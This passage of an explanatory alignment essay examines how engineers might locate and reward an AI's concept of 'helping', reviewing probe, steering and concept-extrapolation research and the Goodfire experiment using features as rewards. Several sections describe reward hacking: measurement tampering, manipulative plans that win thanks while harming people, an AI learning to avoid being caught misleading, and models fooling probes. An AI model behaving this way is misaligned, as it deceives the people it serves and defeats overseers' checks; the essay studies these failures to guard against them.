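Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, using a small trained adapter. The combinations succeeded 72% to 90% of the time in the maze and 0% to 64% of the time in a harder navigation task. These results show that some of these world models hold information in forms that are easy to convert. Nobody in the simulations needed help, so the experiments can't show whether the same is true of social concepts.

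### Broad groups that vision models miss

Even if all networks converged, they might converge on groupings that people don't use. The fox and starfish example comes from research Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in November 2025. An earlier version, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), reports odd-one-out tests at three levels of abstraction. The figures for models show how often they gave the majority's answer.

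| What the question tests | Agreement among people | Original models | Retrained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad groups, such as animals | 62% | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 66% | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% |
| The boundary of a category | 89% | 70% to 94% | up to 93% |

The worst of the original models did little better than guessing on broad groups. One of them represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits, which can share their colours, textures and backgrounds. Koepke and colleagues found that networks agree about broad categories, but "broad" probably means different things in the two studies. A category such as "car" is broad compared with differences in pose, whereas the DeepMind questions depended on larger groups, such as one that includes both cars and aeroplanes.

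To retrain the models, the researchers first fitted a small adapter to one vision model, using a large collection of people's odd-one-out choices. This teacher model agreed with people 61.7% of the time on objects from the same collection that Xu and colleagues used, where disagreement among people limits any model to about 67%. The teacher then answered millions of new questions, and the researchers trained other models on its answers. After this training, the models represented lizards as more similar to other animals. They also got better at learning a category from a single picture in 32 of 40 comparisons.

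Engineers could try something similar with the concept of helping, by collecting people's judgements about scenes and using them to reshape the AI's concept before rewarding it. But the teacher model in this research learned what people tend to choose. If the collection contained few cases like the thanked salesman with the broken gadget, the teacher's judgements of such cases would be guesses, and the AI would learn from them.

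### Typical members

People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models have this structure, using human ratings from the 1970s of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They grouped the items by the activations of more than 40 models, then compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers.

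Models matched people much less well on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar a model's representation of each item, such as "robin", was to its representation of the item's category, such as "bird". The correlation between these similarities and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and about 0.4 at best.

The measure may explain part of this. Fedzechkina and colleagues also got poor results from the representations of single words, but much better ones from expert neurons in the same models. A language model could encode which birds are typical without storing "robin" close to "bird". So the study is stronger evidence that simple word comparisons miss typicality than that the models don't encode it.

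Typicality matters for the version of Byrnes's plan where the AI's reward is proportional to a thought assessor's score. Suppose the assessor gives 0.9 to fetching a dropped pen and 0.3 to turning an unconscious patient. Both count as helping, but the AI gets three times as much reward for fetching the pen. Copying human judgments of typicality wouldn't solve this, because people might also call fetching a pen a more typical example of help, even though they would want the AI to help the patient first.

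### Which concept contains which

A network can also have the right concepts but the wrong relations between them. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) checks for this with a graph of human concepts, ordered from specific to general, and measures how much of a model's uncertainty the graph accounts for. The graph accounts for uncertainty about whether a picture shows a poodle or a golden retriever, since both are dogs, but not about whether it shows a poodle or a mop.

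Applied to helping, the method would treat confusion between comforting and practical help as fairly harmless if the graph placed both under "helping". Confusion between comforting and flattery would be more worrying. But people draw the graph, and they can be wrong. When Boggust and colleagues tried the method with experts, it also revealed ways to improve the human concepts.

Fedzechkina and colleagues found some evidence that language models represent general concepts as containing more specific ones. Of the expert neurons that "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" all shared, 42% were also experts for "animal". In nine other domains the figure was between 32% and 76%, and it was below 15% in all their comparisons with chance. This shows that the general word is closely connected to the specific ones, but not necessarily that it contains them, since a word like "vet" might share many of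 the same neurons.

### From cats and robins to helping

Most of these tests use objects and nouns. People can usually recognise a cat from its shape, but to recognise help they often need to know what someone wanted and what would have happened otherwise. Xu and colleagues did find that models could supply the right word for concepts of varying abstractness and for different parts of speech, but their odd-one-out comparison with people used objects.

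An overall score can also obscure a single important error. A correlation of 0.79 over 1,000 pairs of words would barely change if a model had the similarity of "benefit" and "gratitude" badly wrong. A high correlation is also compatible with the earlier finding that few human units of meaning match a single atom, because many atoms can jointly produce the right similarities.

In 2026, critics of the platonic hypothesis raised the more basic objection that networks may agree because people made all their data. People photograph what interests them, with cameras designed around human eyesight, and describe the results in human categories. Networks that learn from these records would form similar concepts even if the world had no natural divisions. On this view, an AI trained only on simulations of quantum physics might form concepts people don't have. Koepke and colleagues likewise think overlapping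 internet data would be enough to produce the agreement on broad categories.

This weakens the case for natural abstractions, but it is less of a problem for Byrnes's plan. The plan only requires the AI that the engineers build to have the concept of helping, not every possible mind. That AI would read human language and watch films about people, and to predict what people write about helping, it would have to keep track of how they use the word. Shared data is therefore a reason to expect a match. But the match depends on what training data the developers choose, so results from today's networks would be a poor guide to an AI that learned mostly in simulated mazes.

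Training on human language may also not be enough to match human concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, older models that learned from both text and images. Both did about as well as the better vision models on the odd-one-out questions, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones. A brain-like AI would learn from its own actions and rewards as well as from text, so it might plan with a different concept of helping than the one a word-based similarity test would measure.

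## Tests that tell the candidates apart

Similarity scores can show that an AI's concepts are roughly like people's, but engineers with four candidates for "helping" still have to choose one. Byrnes suggests checking a candidate by studying when it is active and what it connects to. A candidate's activity is easier to test than its connections. Engineers look for scenes where some candidates are active and others aren't, ask people whether each scene shows helping, and drop the candidates that don't match people's answers.

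### Scenes that separate four candidates

| Scene | BENEFIT | COMPLIANCE | THANKS | MENTION |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A neighbour clears ice from a path at night, and nobody ever learns it was there | yes | no | no | no |
| A boy throws away his sister's medicine because she tells him to | no | yes | no | no |
| A friend calls a hopeless audition song perfect, and the singer thanks him and fails | no | no | yes | no |
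| A man says he will help his cousin move house and never turns up | no | no | no | yes |

Most people would call only the first of these helping, which leaves BENEFIT. Each scene activates a single candidate, so the table is easy to read, but it uses more scenes than it needs. Two yes/no scenes have four possible pairs of answers, enough to give each candidate its own pair:

| Scene | BENEFIT | COMPLIANCE | THANKS | MENTION |
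| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passer-by stops a runaway pram before anyone can ask, and the father says "thank you" | yes | no | yes | no |
| A clerk retypes a list that nobody will read because the manager asked, and the manager says "thank you" | no | yes | yes | no |

If people say that the passer-by is helping and the clerk isn't, only BENEFIT matches.

This works if one candidate is exactly right and the engineers can read every candidate without error. If one reading in ten is wrong, BENEFIT is read correctly in both scenes only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the engineers would reject it almost one time in five even though it is the right candidate. With five scenes of each kind and a majority vote, BENEFIT passes about 98% of the time. That figure assumes the errors are independent, which is unlikely if all five scenes of a kind come from the same television series.

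Relying on two scenes is a bigger problem if no candidate is right. The four candidates cover all four possible pairs of answers, so one of them will always match people's answers, whatever people mean by "helping". Ten scenes have 1,024 possible sets of answers and four candidates can match at most four of them, so a random set of answers would match a candidate only about 0.4% of the time. A candidate that is almost right is much harder to rule out. One that is wrong about 1% of scenes will pass ten random scenes 90% of the time, and engineers would need about 300 random scenes for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

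### Finding the disagreements automatically

Random scenes reveal rare disagreements slowly, and handwritten scenes cover only the distinctions the engineers have thought of. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a program to look for the disagreements instead. Its running example is a set of labelled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can get them all right by recognising either the animal or the background, so the labels don't favour either method.

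The method trains one network with several output classifiers, called *heads*, all of which must classify the labelled photographs correctly. The network also trains on unlabelled photographs, some of which show cows on sand. Training pushes the heads' predictions on these to be statistically independent, so that one head's prediction is no guide to another's. Lee and colleagues chose independence rather than disagreement because a head could contradict another every time while relying on the same feature. The program then picks the photographs on which the heads differ most, a person labels a few of them, though one photograph of a cow in a desert may be enough, and the program selects the head with the most correct predictions.

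One test used photographs of birds. In the labelled set, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, while the unlabelled set included the other combinations. On the hardest combination, the chosen head was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained networks. Adding the selection step to the ordinary pair raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ. With four extra labels, the method beat two others that had 128. It did less well on celebrity photographs, where it got 55.0% on the hardest group. An older method reached 81.1% there, but only when researchers tuned it using labels for the groups.

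Engineers could do the same with probes on an AI's activations. They would label scenes where all four candidates are active, like the ladder, and scenes where none is, then add a large unlabelled set of scenes from hospitals, offices and salesrooms. One head might learn to detect BENEFIT and another THANKS, and the program would select the scene of the nurse with the unconscious patient even if no engineer had thought of it.

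Requiring independence doesn't suit BENEFIT and THANKS, though, because the real concepts tend to occur together. If each is present in half the scenes, independent heads would disagree about half of them, while the real concepts may disagree about only a tenth. The training would then force the heads apart on scenes where the concepts agree. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call the true frequency of disagreement the *mix rate*, and prove that the older method is guaranteed to give the correct pair of concepts the best possible score only at one particular mix rate. ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", where *concept extrapolation* means deciding how a concept applies to cases unlike any it was learned from.

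ACE trains the heads to disagree only on the scenes where they are already most likely to disagree. Suppose the first head gives a 0.3 chance that a scene shows helping, and the second gives 0.8. The chance of "no" from the first and "yes" from the second is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. ACE ranks all the unlabelled scenes by each of these two probabilities. With 1,000 scenes and an assumed mix rate of at least 10%, it takes the top 50 scenes from each ranking and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only those scenes. Then it ranks all the scenes again.

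Daniels and colleagues also tried the bird photographs with some mismatched backgrounds among the labelled ones.

| Method | Right about the bird | Other head right about the background | Right about the bird in the hardest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| *Diversify and Disambiguate* | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, assuming a mix rate of at least 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
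| ACE, assuming at least 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |

ACE's clearest gain is on the background figures, where its other head had learned something much closer to a real concept. In the hardest group, the gap between ACE and the older method is smaller than the variation between runs. The last row shows how much the results depend on the assumed mix rate. Engineers can estimate this rate by raising the assumed value until the heads can no longer satisfy it and their errors jump. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on real photographs, but the researchers knew the right answers when they chose the cut-off for a "jump".

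A test closer to the leaking roof involved *measurement tampering*, in which an AI makes its sensors report a good result that hasn't happened. Painting over a damp stain is an example. ACE had to tell real successes from faked ones after seeing labels only for cases where the sensors were accurate. On a task about guarding a diamond, it came within about a percentage point of the best method, which trains a probe to detect evidence of tampering. That method also did best on a task about events in generated stories, but ACE clearly beat the other baselines there.

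Both approaches can fail because heads can disagree about so many features. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes images of two zeros, one above the other, labelled "zero", and two ones labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a zero is also enough to get the labels right, as are hundreds of other fragments. The unlabelled images determine which of these features predict different labels. If they contain a zero above a one, the useful split is between the top and bottom digits, but if they contain digits cut in half, a different split is useful.

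An engineer who chooses the unlabelled scenes also partly chooses the candidates. If help earns thanks in every scene, no amount of training will separate BENEFIT from THANKS. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may also disagree over features unrelated to the intended concept. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that the best learning algorithm depends on the unlabelled data, that using the second-best one can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that looking for more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem in practice.

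### Strengthening and removing a candidate

Engineers can find out what a candidate connects to by changing its strength and seeing what else changes. An AI doesn't necessarily use every pattern that can be read from its activations, and watching when a pattern is active won't show whether the AI uses it.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for reading concepts with methods for changing them, using 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma language models. In the detection test, a method had to pick out passages that expressed a concept. Some of the wrong passages used a related word in another sense, as a passage about a dental bridge would if the concept were "Golden Gate Bridge". In the steering test, another language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The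 overall score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtracting averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| A direction trained for both jobs at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not tested |
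| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Probes were among the best methods for detection but close to useless for steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept raised the detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157.

A good direction for reading a concept can be a bad one for steering it. Suppose the first of two units holds the amount of helping plus the volume of the soundtrack, and the second holds the volume alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the amount of helping exactly, so the ideal probe is (1, −1). But more helping in a scene raises only the first unit, so the direction to add is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would raise helping by 2 and lower the volume by 1. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found a more extreme mismatch in language models, where adding a direction that correctly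 detects a concept can systematically suppress that concept.

Sparse autoencoders did better in later comparisons. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using forum posts already tagged by topic, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. On several forums these features steered about as well as one of the fine-tuning methods in *AxBench*, though still worse than asking the model in words. Dropping a filter that checked each feature's effect on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen for detecting concepts also steered fairly well. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) likewise found that methods ranked the same way on detection and steering, although it used only ten concepts.

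This gives only limited reason to expect a good feature for "helping". Keeping the best 50 matches shows that some topics have a good feature, but engineers need one for "helping" specifically. The *AxBench* concepts came from autoencoder labels, which Wu and colleagues say lean towards single words and miss abstract ideas.

Poor steering also doesn't disqualify a candidate, because the thought assessor in Byrnes's plan only has to read. What engineers want from an intervention is evidence that the AI uses the candidate when it predicts and plans. They can get some by removing it. If v is the candidate's direction, with length 1, and h is an activation, then

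h without the candidate = h − (v·h)v

In the toy world model, v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the clip of the woman carrying her neighbour's shopping gives the activation h = (3, 4, 1). Here v·h is 5, so removal leaves (3, 4, 1) − (3, 4, 0) = (0, 0, 1). The clip of the man carrying his own shopping shows no helping. Its v·h is 0, so its activation stays at (4, −3, 1). *SwordBench* (2026) uses this operation on image models and checks for both effects. Removing a concept should make the model respond to a picture that has the concept as it would to a matching picture without it, and should leave performance unchanged on pictures that lack the concept.

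For the ladder scene, engineers could remove a candidate and see how the AI's predictions change. Without BENEFIT, it should rate the neighbour as less likely to get down safely. Without THANKS, it should stop predicting a smile, and without MENTION, the word "help". If removing the supposed BENEFIT affects only the prediction of a smile, the engineers have probably found THANKS instead.

Engineers should also look for side effects well away from the scene. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) criticises *AxBench* for checking only fluency and instruction following, and an AI could remain fluent after losing its concept of a promise. Passing all these checks wouldn't prove that the direction is right, since many directions can have the same effect. A failure doesn't prove much by itself either. Boxo and colleagues had to remove dozens of directions for deception, and the AI might likewise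 have a second copy of the information that engineers removed.

### Checking that a probe has not learned its own answer

A probe on a layer with 4,096 units has 4,096 weights to adjust, so if it trains on 300 scenes, it can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even labels decided by coin flips. A probe trained on coin flips will do no better than chance on new scenes, but a flexible probe can still succeed there by memorising something that recurs, such as which characters tend to be kind.

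A *control task* measures how well a probe can memorise. Engineers might flip a coin for each character and use the result to label every scene in which that character acts. The labels have nothing to do with helping, so a probe that predicts them in new scenes must have memorised each character's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. If one probe scores 95% on helping and 90% on the coin flips, its selectivity is 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 88% and 55% has a selectivity of 33 points, and is better evidence that the activations represent helping. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, covers control tasks alongside methods that test probes by intervention.

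The search for candidates needs a control as well. A candidate whose yes/no outputs are random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right on all ten scenes in a test. If engineers try 1,000 such candidates, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes. They should hold back some scenes for the final test, and run the same search for a made-up concept to see how good a match can arise by chance.

MENTION would easily pass a control task, because it is a real feature that works on new scenes. To detect it, engineers need to compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the suspected shortcut. One such baseline, counting words, scored 0.914 in *AxBench* without using a model's internals, so a probe's 0.940 is less impressive than it seems. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues made another by training probes on false positives. If a probe for helping does no better than one trained on scenes that merely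 resemble helping, its accuracy is poor evidence that it detects helping.

Some researchers hoped to find concepts without human labels, so that a probe wouldn't learn people's mistakes. One method, *contrast-consistent search*, looked for a language model's knowledge by finding a probe that gives confident, opposite answers for a statement and its negation, as a probe for truth should. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can meet this requirement too.

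A probe could track whether a question is about an animal. It would answer "true" to the "yes" version of every animal question and "false" to the "no" version, and do the reverse for every other question. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident but unrelated to truth. In experiments, the unsupervised methods found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, which in some settings wasn't knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues proposed sanity checks for later methods but expected the problem to persist. For instance, such a method may be unable to distinguish the model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

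*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) supports the warning by showing that different concepts can explain exactly the same activations. For example, if a unit is on in half of all scenes, it may reflect a concept present in exactly those scenes, or a concept present in three quarters of all scenes that turns the unit on in two thirds of the scenes where it is present. Extra assumptions can rule out some alternatives, but engineers who want to find the concept people mean by "helping" will have to supply human judgements at some point.

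### Unforeseen cases and disputed scenes

Passing 300 random scenes and every control is good evidence that a candidate errs on less than about 1% of scenes of that kind. This evidence doesn't apply to other kinds of scene, and an AI's own progress can produce new ones. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that gets reward for images of smiling people, all of which have "happy" written on them. The expression and the word always appear together until the AI learns to edit the text. Before then, engineers testing candidates for "smiling" might have no reason to include a frowning person captioned "happy".

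Even when engineers foresee a case, the old concept may not determine an answer. Armstrong points out that the everyday idea of temperature has two successors, the quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. Neither is a mistake. If "helping" splits like this when people have options they lack today, a test can show that two candidates diverge, but people will have to decide which to keep.

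Disagreement among people causes trouble much sooner. The scene with the clerk who retypes the useless list is one of the two that separated the four candidates, and people may well disagree about whether the clerk is helping. If a small majority says yes, the answers for the two scenes become "yes" and "yes", and the winner changes from BENEFIT to THANKS, so a few votes would have changed the AI's goal. Engineers should drop a disputed scene from the test or settle it openly when they decide what they mean by "helping", because averaging the votes hides that choice.

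### When no candidate fits

Some results should lead engineers to reject every candidate. Take two scenes on which people would mostly agree:

- A neighbour clears ice from a path at night, and nobody ever learns it was there.
- A thief drops a stolen wallet while running away, and a hungry man finds it and buys dinner.

Most people would say that the neighbour helped, which rules out COMPLIANCE, THANKS and MENTION. They would also say that the thief didn't help the hungry man. BENEFIT is active in that case, because the thief's action left the man better off, so it is ruled out too. People seem to count an action as help only if it was intended to help, and none of the four candidates represents that intention.

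A failure on one odd scene could be a misreading, so engineers should repeat the test with different accidents, settings and wordings. If the failure persists, BENEFIT is the wrong concept, even if it did well on other tests. Engineers should also reject a candidate that does no better than word counting or a deliberately wrong probe, or one that works in home scenes but fails in office scenes. If removing a candidate never affects what the AI predicts or plans, they have no good reason to think the AI uses it. If people can't agree even on ordinary scenes, no candidate can pass because the target itself is faulty.

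Setting the pass mark before running any of these tests helps, because engineers who have spent months on a search will be tempted to accept the best candidate even if none is good enough.

The AI may still have the concept even if engineers reject all the candidates. They can check by testing what it predicts people will say about the thief. If it expects them to say that the thief didn't help, it has the relevant information somewhere, and either the search missed it or the information is spread over several pieces. Searching again then makes sense, perhaps starting from scenes that differ only in what someone intended. If the AI expects people to credit the thief with helping, it needs more experience of accidents and intentions before anyone uses the word again.

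## Rewarding one candidate or several

Testing may leave engineers with more than one candidate. Suppose they rule out MENTION, but people disagree about so many of the other scenes that the engineers can't rule out BENEFIT, COMPLIANCE or THANKS. They could then reward one of the three or some combination.

### Three plans for the AI to choose from

Say the AI is comparing three plans, and each candidate responds to each plan with the strength shown here:

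| Plan | BENEFIT | COMPLIANCE | THANKS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: mend a fence when the owner asks, and get thanked | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B: charm the owner into a repair that does almost nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| C: clear ice from a path at night, unasked and unnoticed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The AI's choice depends on how the engineers combine the scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
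| Use BENEFIT alone | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | C |
| Add the scores | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 | B |
| Take the lowest score | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A |
| Add their square roots | 2.51 | 2.68 | 1.58 | B |
| Count nothing above 1, then add | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | A |
| Multiply the scores | 0.343 | 0.12 | 0.009 | A |
| Add, but only if BENEFIT is at least 0.5 | 2.1 | rejected | 1.1 | A |

The valence of a thought is roughly a weighted sum over its pieces, so if engineers simply gave all three concepts a high valence, their contributions would add. Combining them by any other rule requires a separate thought assessor for each candidate and a reward function that combines the assessors' scores.

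Byrnes thinks adding the scores is probably a bad idea, because a plan could be catastrophic on all but one score and make up for it with an astronomical result on the last. Before adding, he would apply a function with strongly diminishing returns, set minimum acceptable scores, or do both. He claims no expertise in the details, but they affect which plan wins. B still wins if the scores are replaced by their square roots, which have diminishing returns, but not if each score is capped at 1.

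The lowest-score rule also avoids B, but it gives C the same 0.1 as B, even though C helps someone more than any other plan does. If the engineers also required a score of at least 0.5, the AI would never clear the ice.

If plan A isn't available, adding, square roots, the cap and multiplication all rank B above C, and the lowest-score rule ties them. C wins only under the two rules that give BENEFIT a special role. So engineers who combine the candidates still have to decide which one they meant.

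Adding the scores also makes the ranking depend on their units, and nothing in an AI's activations fixes how large a score of 1 should be for THANKS compared with BENEFIT. If the engineers divide every THANKS score by ten, the sums become 1.47 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.01 for C, and B drops from first to last. Multiplying avoids this, because dividing one candidate's scores by ten divides every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged.

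The right rule also depends on how the candidates are related. Three noisy readings of the same concept are worth averaging, because their errors partly cancel. If the candidates are fragments such as HOME HELP and OFFICE HELP, the engineers should take the highest score, because the lowest-score rule would reject all help at home for not happening in an office. Minimum scores make most sense for separate requirements like the ones Byrnes had in mind, which include being helpful, deceiving nobody, not tampering with the AI's own learning process, and nobody getting hurt. A good result on one of these does not make up for failing another. But BENEFIT, COMPLIANCE and THANKS are rival readings of one word, so a low score on one of them need not mean failure, as when a nurse helps an unconscious patient who cannot give thanks.

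### How a small difference grows

Even when the candidates agree about nearly everything, the choice among them can matter, depending on how hard the AI searches for a plan with a high score.

Suppose they reward THANKS. Across possible plans, THANKS and BENEFIT both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The AI considers several plans and carries out the one with the highest THANKS. On average, that plan's THANKS score is 1.54 if the AI considers ten plans and 4.86 if it considers a million. Its BENEFIT averages 0.9 times as much, so the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.49. This is a fairly mild problem, since the AI still does more good the more plans it considers.

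The problem becomes severe if a few plans differ in kind from the rest. If one plan in 1,000 is a manipulation that scores 10 on THANKS and −5 on BENEFIT, the correlation between the two scores over all plans is still about 0.8.

| Plans considered | Average BENEFIT without manipulation | Average BENEFIT with manipulation possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | −2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.4 | −5.0 |

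An AI that considers ten plans almost never finds a manipulative one, but an AI that considers a million finds about a thousand, each with a higher THANKS score than any honest plan. Engineers who checked 300 random plans would have a 74% chance of seeing no manipulation.

Taking the lower of the two scores would avoid these plans, because the harm lowers their BENEFIT score. But this works only if at least one candidate gives each bad plan a low score. The engineers' detector for BENEFIT will have errors too, and a wide enough search can find plans that score high on every detector.

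This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that developers can't get rid of this problem and keep an AI's ingenuity, because there is no principled difference between meeting a specification cleverly and exploiting a loophole in it. He grants that chatbots have made the worry seem dated, since a coding assistant asked to fix memory leaks usually won't delete all the code. He attributes this to language models getting most of their abilities by imitating people, and he doesn't expect it to carry over to a brain-like AI.

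Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading". He doesn't think the latter is a simpler idea, since both require a model of what the other person believes, and getting caught has an immediate effect on how that person behaves. For the same reason, an AI that learns from people's reactions would probably arrive at THANKS before BENEFIT. Engineers therefore may not be able to stop the training after the AI settles on the intended concept but before it discovers the loophole.

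### An experiment with features as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire tried something close to the reward step of Byrnes's plan on an existing language model. They wanted the model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to make fewer false claims when writing long factual answers. Checking such claims usually takes a larger model with a search engine, which is expensive, so the team trained probes to predict the larger model's verdicts from Gemma's activations and used the probes' scores as the reward.

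The system has four probes. As Gemma answers a question, the first marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim, and the second estimates the chance that the claim is false. If that chance is high enough, Gemma gets a separate prompt in which it can maintain, retract or correct the claim. The third probe scores retractions and the fourth scores corrections. All four were trained on judgements from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web when checking the claims.

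The researchers calculated the reward by multiplying the probe's score by two others, one for readability and one for staying on topic, so gibberish gets almost no reward even if a probe scores it highly. They expected good retractions to be easier to learn than good corrections, because a retraction doesn't have to supply the right answer. To stop the model from retracting everything, they adjusted the reward during training to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40.

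With the full system, the model made 58% fewer false claims than the original. It wrote 32 responses to each suspect claim, inserted the one the probes scored highest into its answer, and then continued. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 percentage points of the reduction to the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with, 13 to fixing or withdrawing false claims, and 35 to the effect of the inserted corrections on what the model wrote next.

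So the reward accounts for only part of the reduction. The original model, which wasn't trained on the probes' scores, achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when the first two probes interrupted it and its corrections went into the text. The trained system's probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

Two other results are encouraging for Byrnes's plan. The researchers had Gemma grade its own responses from 1 to 10, and compared this with using the probes to choose among 256 responses. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contained information about the quality of its corrections that was missing from its grades. Scoring the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

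The danger was that Gemma would learn to score well on the probes while still making false claims. This can happen in two ways. Training can lead the model to write false sentences that a probe scores as good corrections. It can also change the model's activations so that the probe gives a high score without the sentences improving.

Prasad and colleagues blocked the second route by running the trained model's responses through a frozen copy of the original model and computing the reward from probes on the copy's activations. The model in training could then raise its score only by changing what it wrote. The scores for readability and relevance limited the first route but couldn't block it.

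Later checks found no sign of cheating. Gemini, not the probes, judged the final results. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not become vague. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. But Gemini had also supplied the probes' labels, using the same prompts and tools, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would not show up. The researchers audited samples by hand to reduce this risk. They conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than fooling the probe, though they accept that more training might reverse this.

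More generally, a detector matches its concept only on the kinds of cases used to build it. An AI rewarded for high readings will seek them whether or not they are correct. How soon it finds incorrect ones depends on how common they are, how hard it searches, and whether it can alter the detector's input. Gemma was trained for only 360 steps on one narrow task.

The frozen copy would also be much harder to use with a brain-like AI. Gemma's finished text could be passed to a separate model, but Byrnes's thought assessor scores the thoughts themselves, which are activity in the world model that is still learning. A frozen copy of that world model could process descriptions of the AI's plans, but it would interpret them less and less accurately as the AI learned things the copy had not.

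### When the world model keeps learning

Engineers could instead freeze only the assessor and let it keep reading the current world model. The assessor's pattern then stays fixed while the activity it reads can shift. Suppose further learning turns the AI's direction for BENEFIT by ten degrees a month, always the same way. The assessor's response to an act of helping falls to 87% of its original strength after three months, to half after six and to nothing after nine. Meanwhile, the direction for something else may have turned towards the assessor's. Byrnes mentions the extreme case in which a frozen assessor ends up pointing at something completely random.

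The Goodfire experiment is slightly reassuring here, because its reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's. But the model had only learned to correct itself better, whereas Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to keep learning how the world works for as long as it runs.

The engineers could keep the assessor up to date by periodically showing the AI more labelled videos. That reopens the earlier problem, because each round of labels is another chance for the AI's desires to fit the labelling process instead of the concept. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a dilemma. If updates continue, new technologies will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer mean what the engineers intended. But the old labels also lose their original meaning if updates stop, because the world and the AI's understanding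 of it keep changing. Byrnes found both options unacceptable, and kept rejecting a plan for one of these problems and then its replacement for the other. By July 2026 he thought the answer was mostly to keep updating, partly because people already live that way.

Even an assessor that tracks the concept perfectly can face cases with no definite answer. Byrnes describes a concept such as "human flourishing" as a set of associations bundled together because they usually occur together. "Helping" is similar, since a helper usually does what someone wants, leaves them better off and respects their judgement. Byrnes gives the example of an AI considering whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so might relieve the person's misery but go against everything they would have asked for, so it fits some of the associations very well and others very badly.

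Nobody knows what an AI would do then. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers several outcomes. The AI might form a preference more or less at random, or come to dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused old concept with new ones. The new concepts would start with neutral valence, so the AI would be indifferent to the things the engineers had taught it to care about.

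People face such cases too, but they can check their own valence, and their innate social drives keep giving them new evidence. Byrnes suspects that this misleads engineers. When they test "flourishing" or "helpfulness" on a strange scenario, they rely on their own moral sense, so the concept seems to extend to new cases remarkably well. An AI that has only learned the associations may make mistakes that look obvious to a person.

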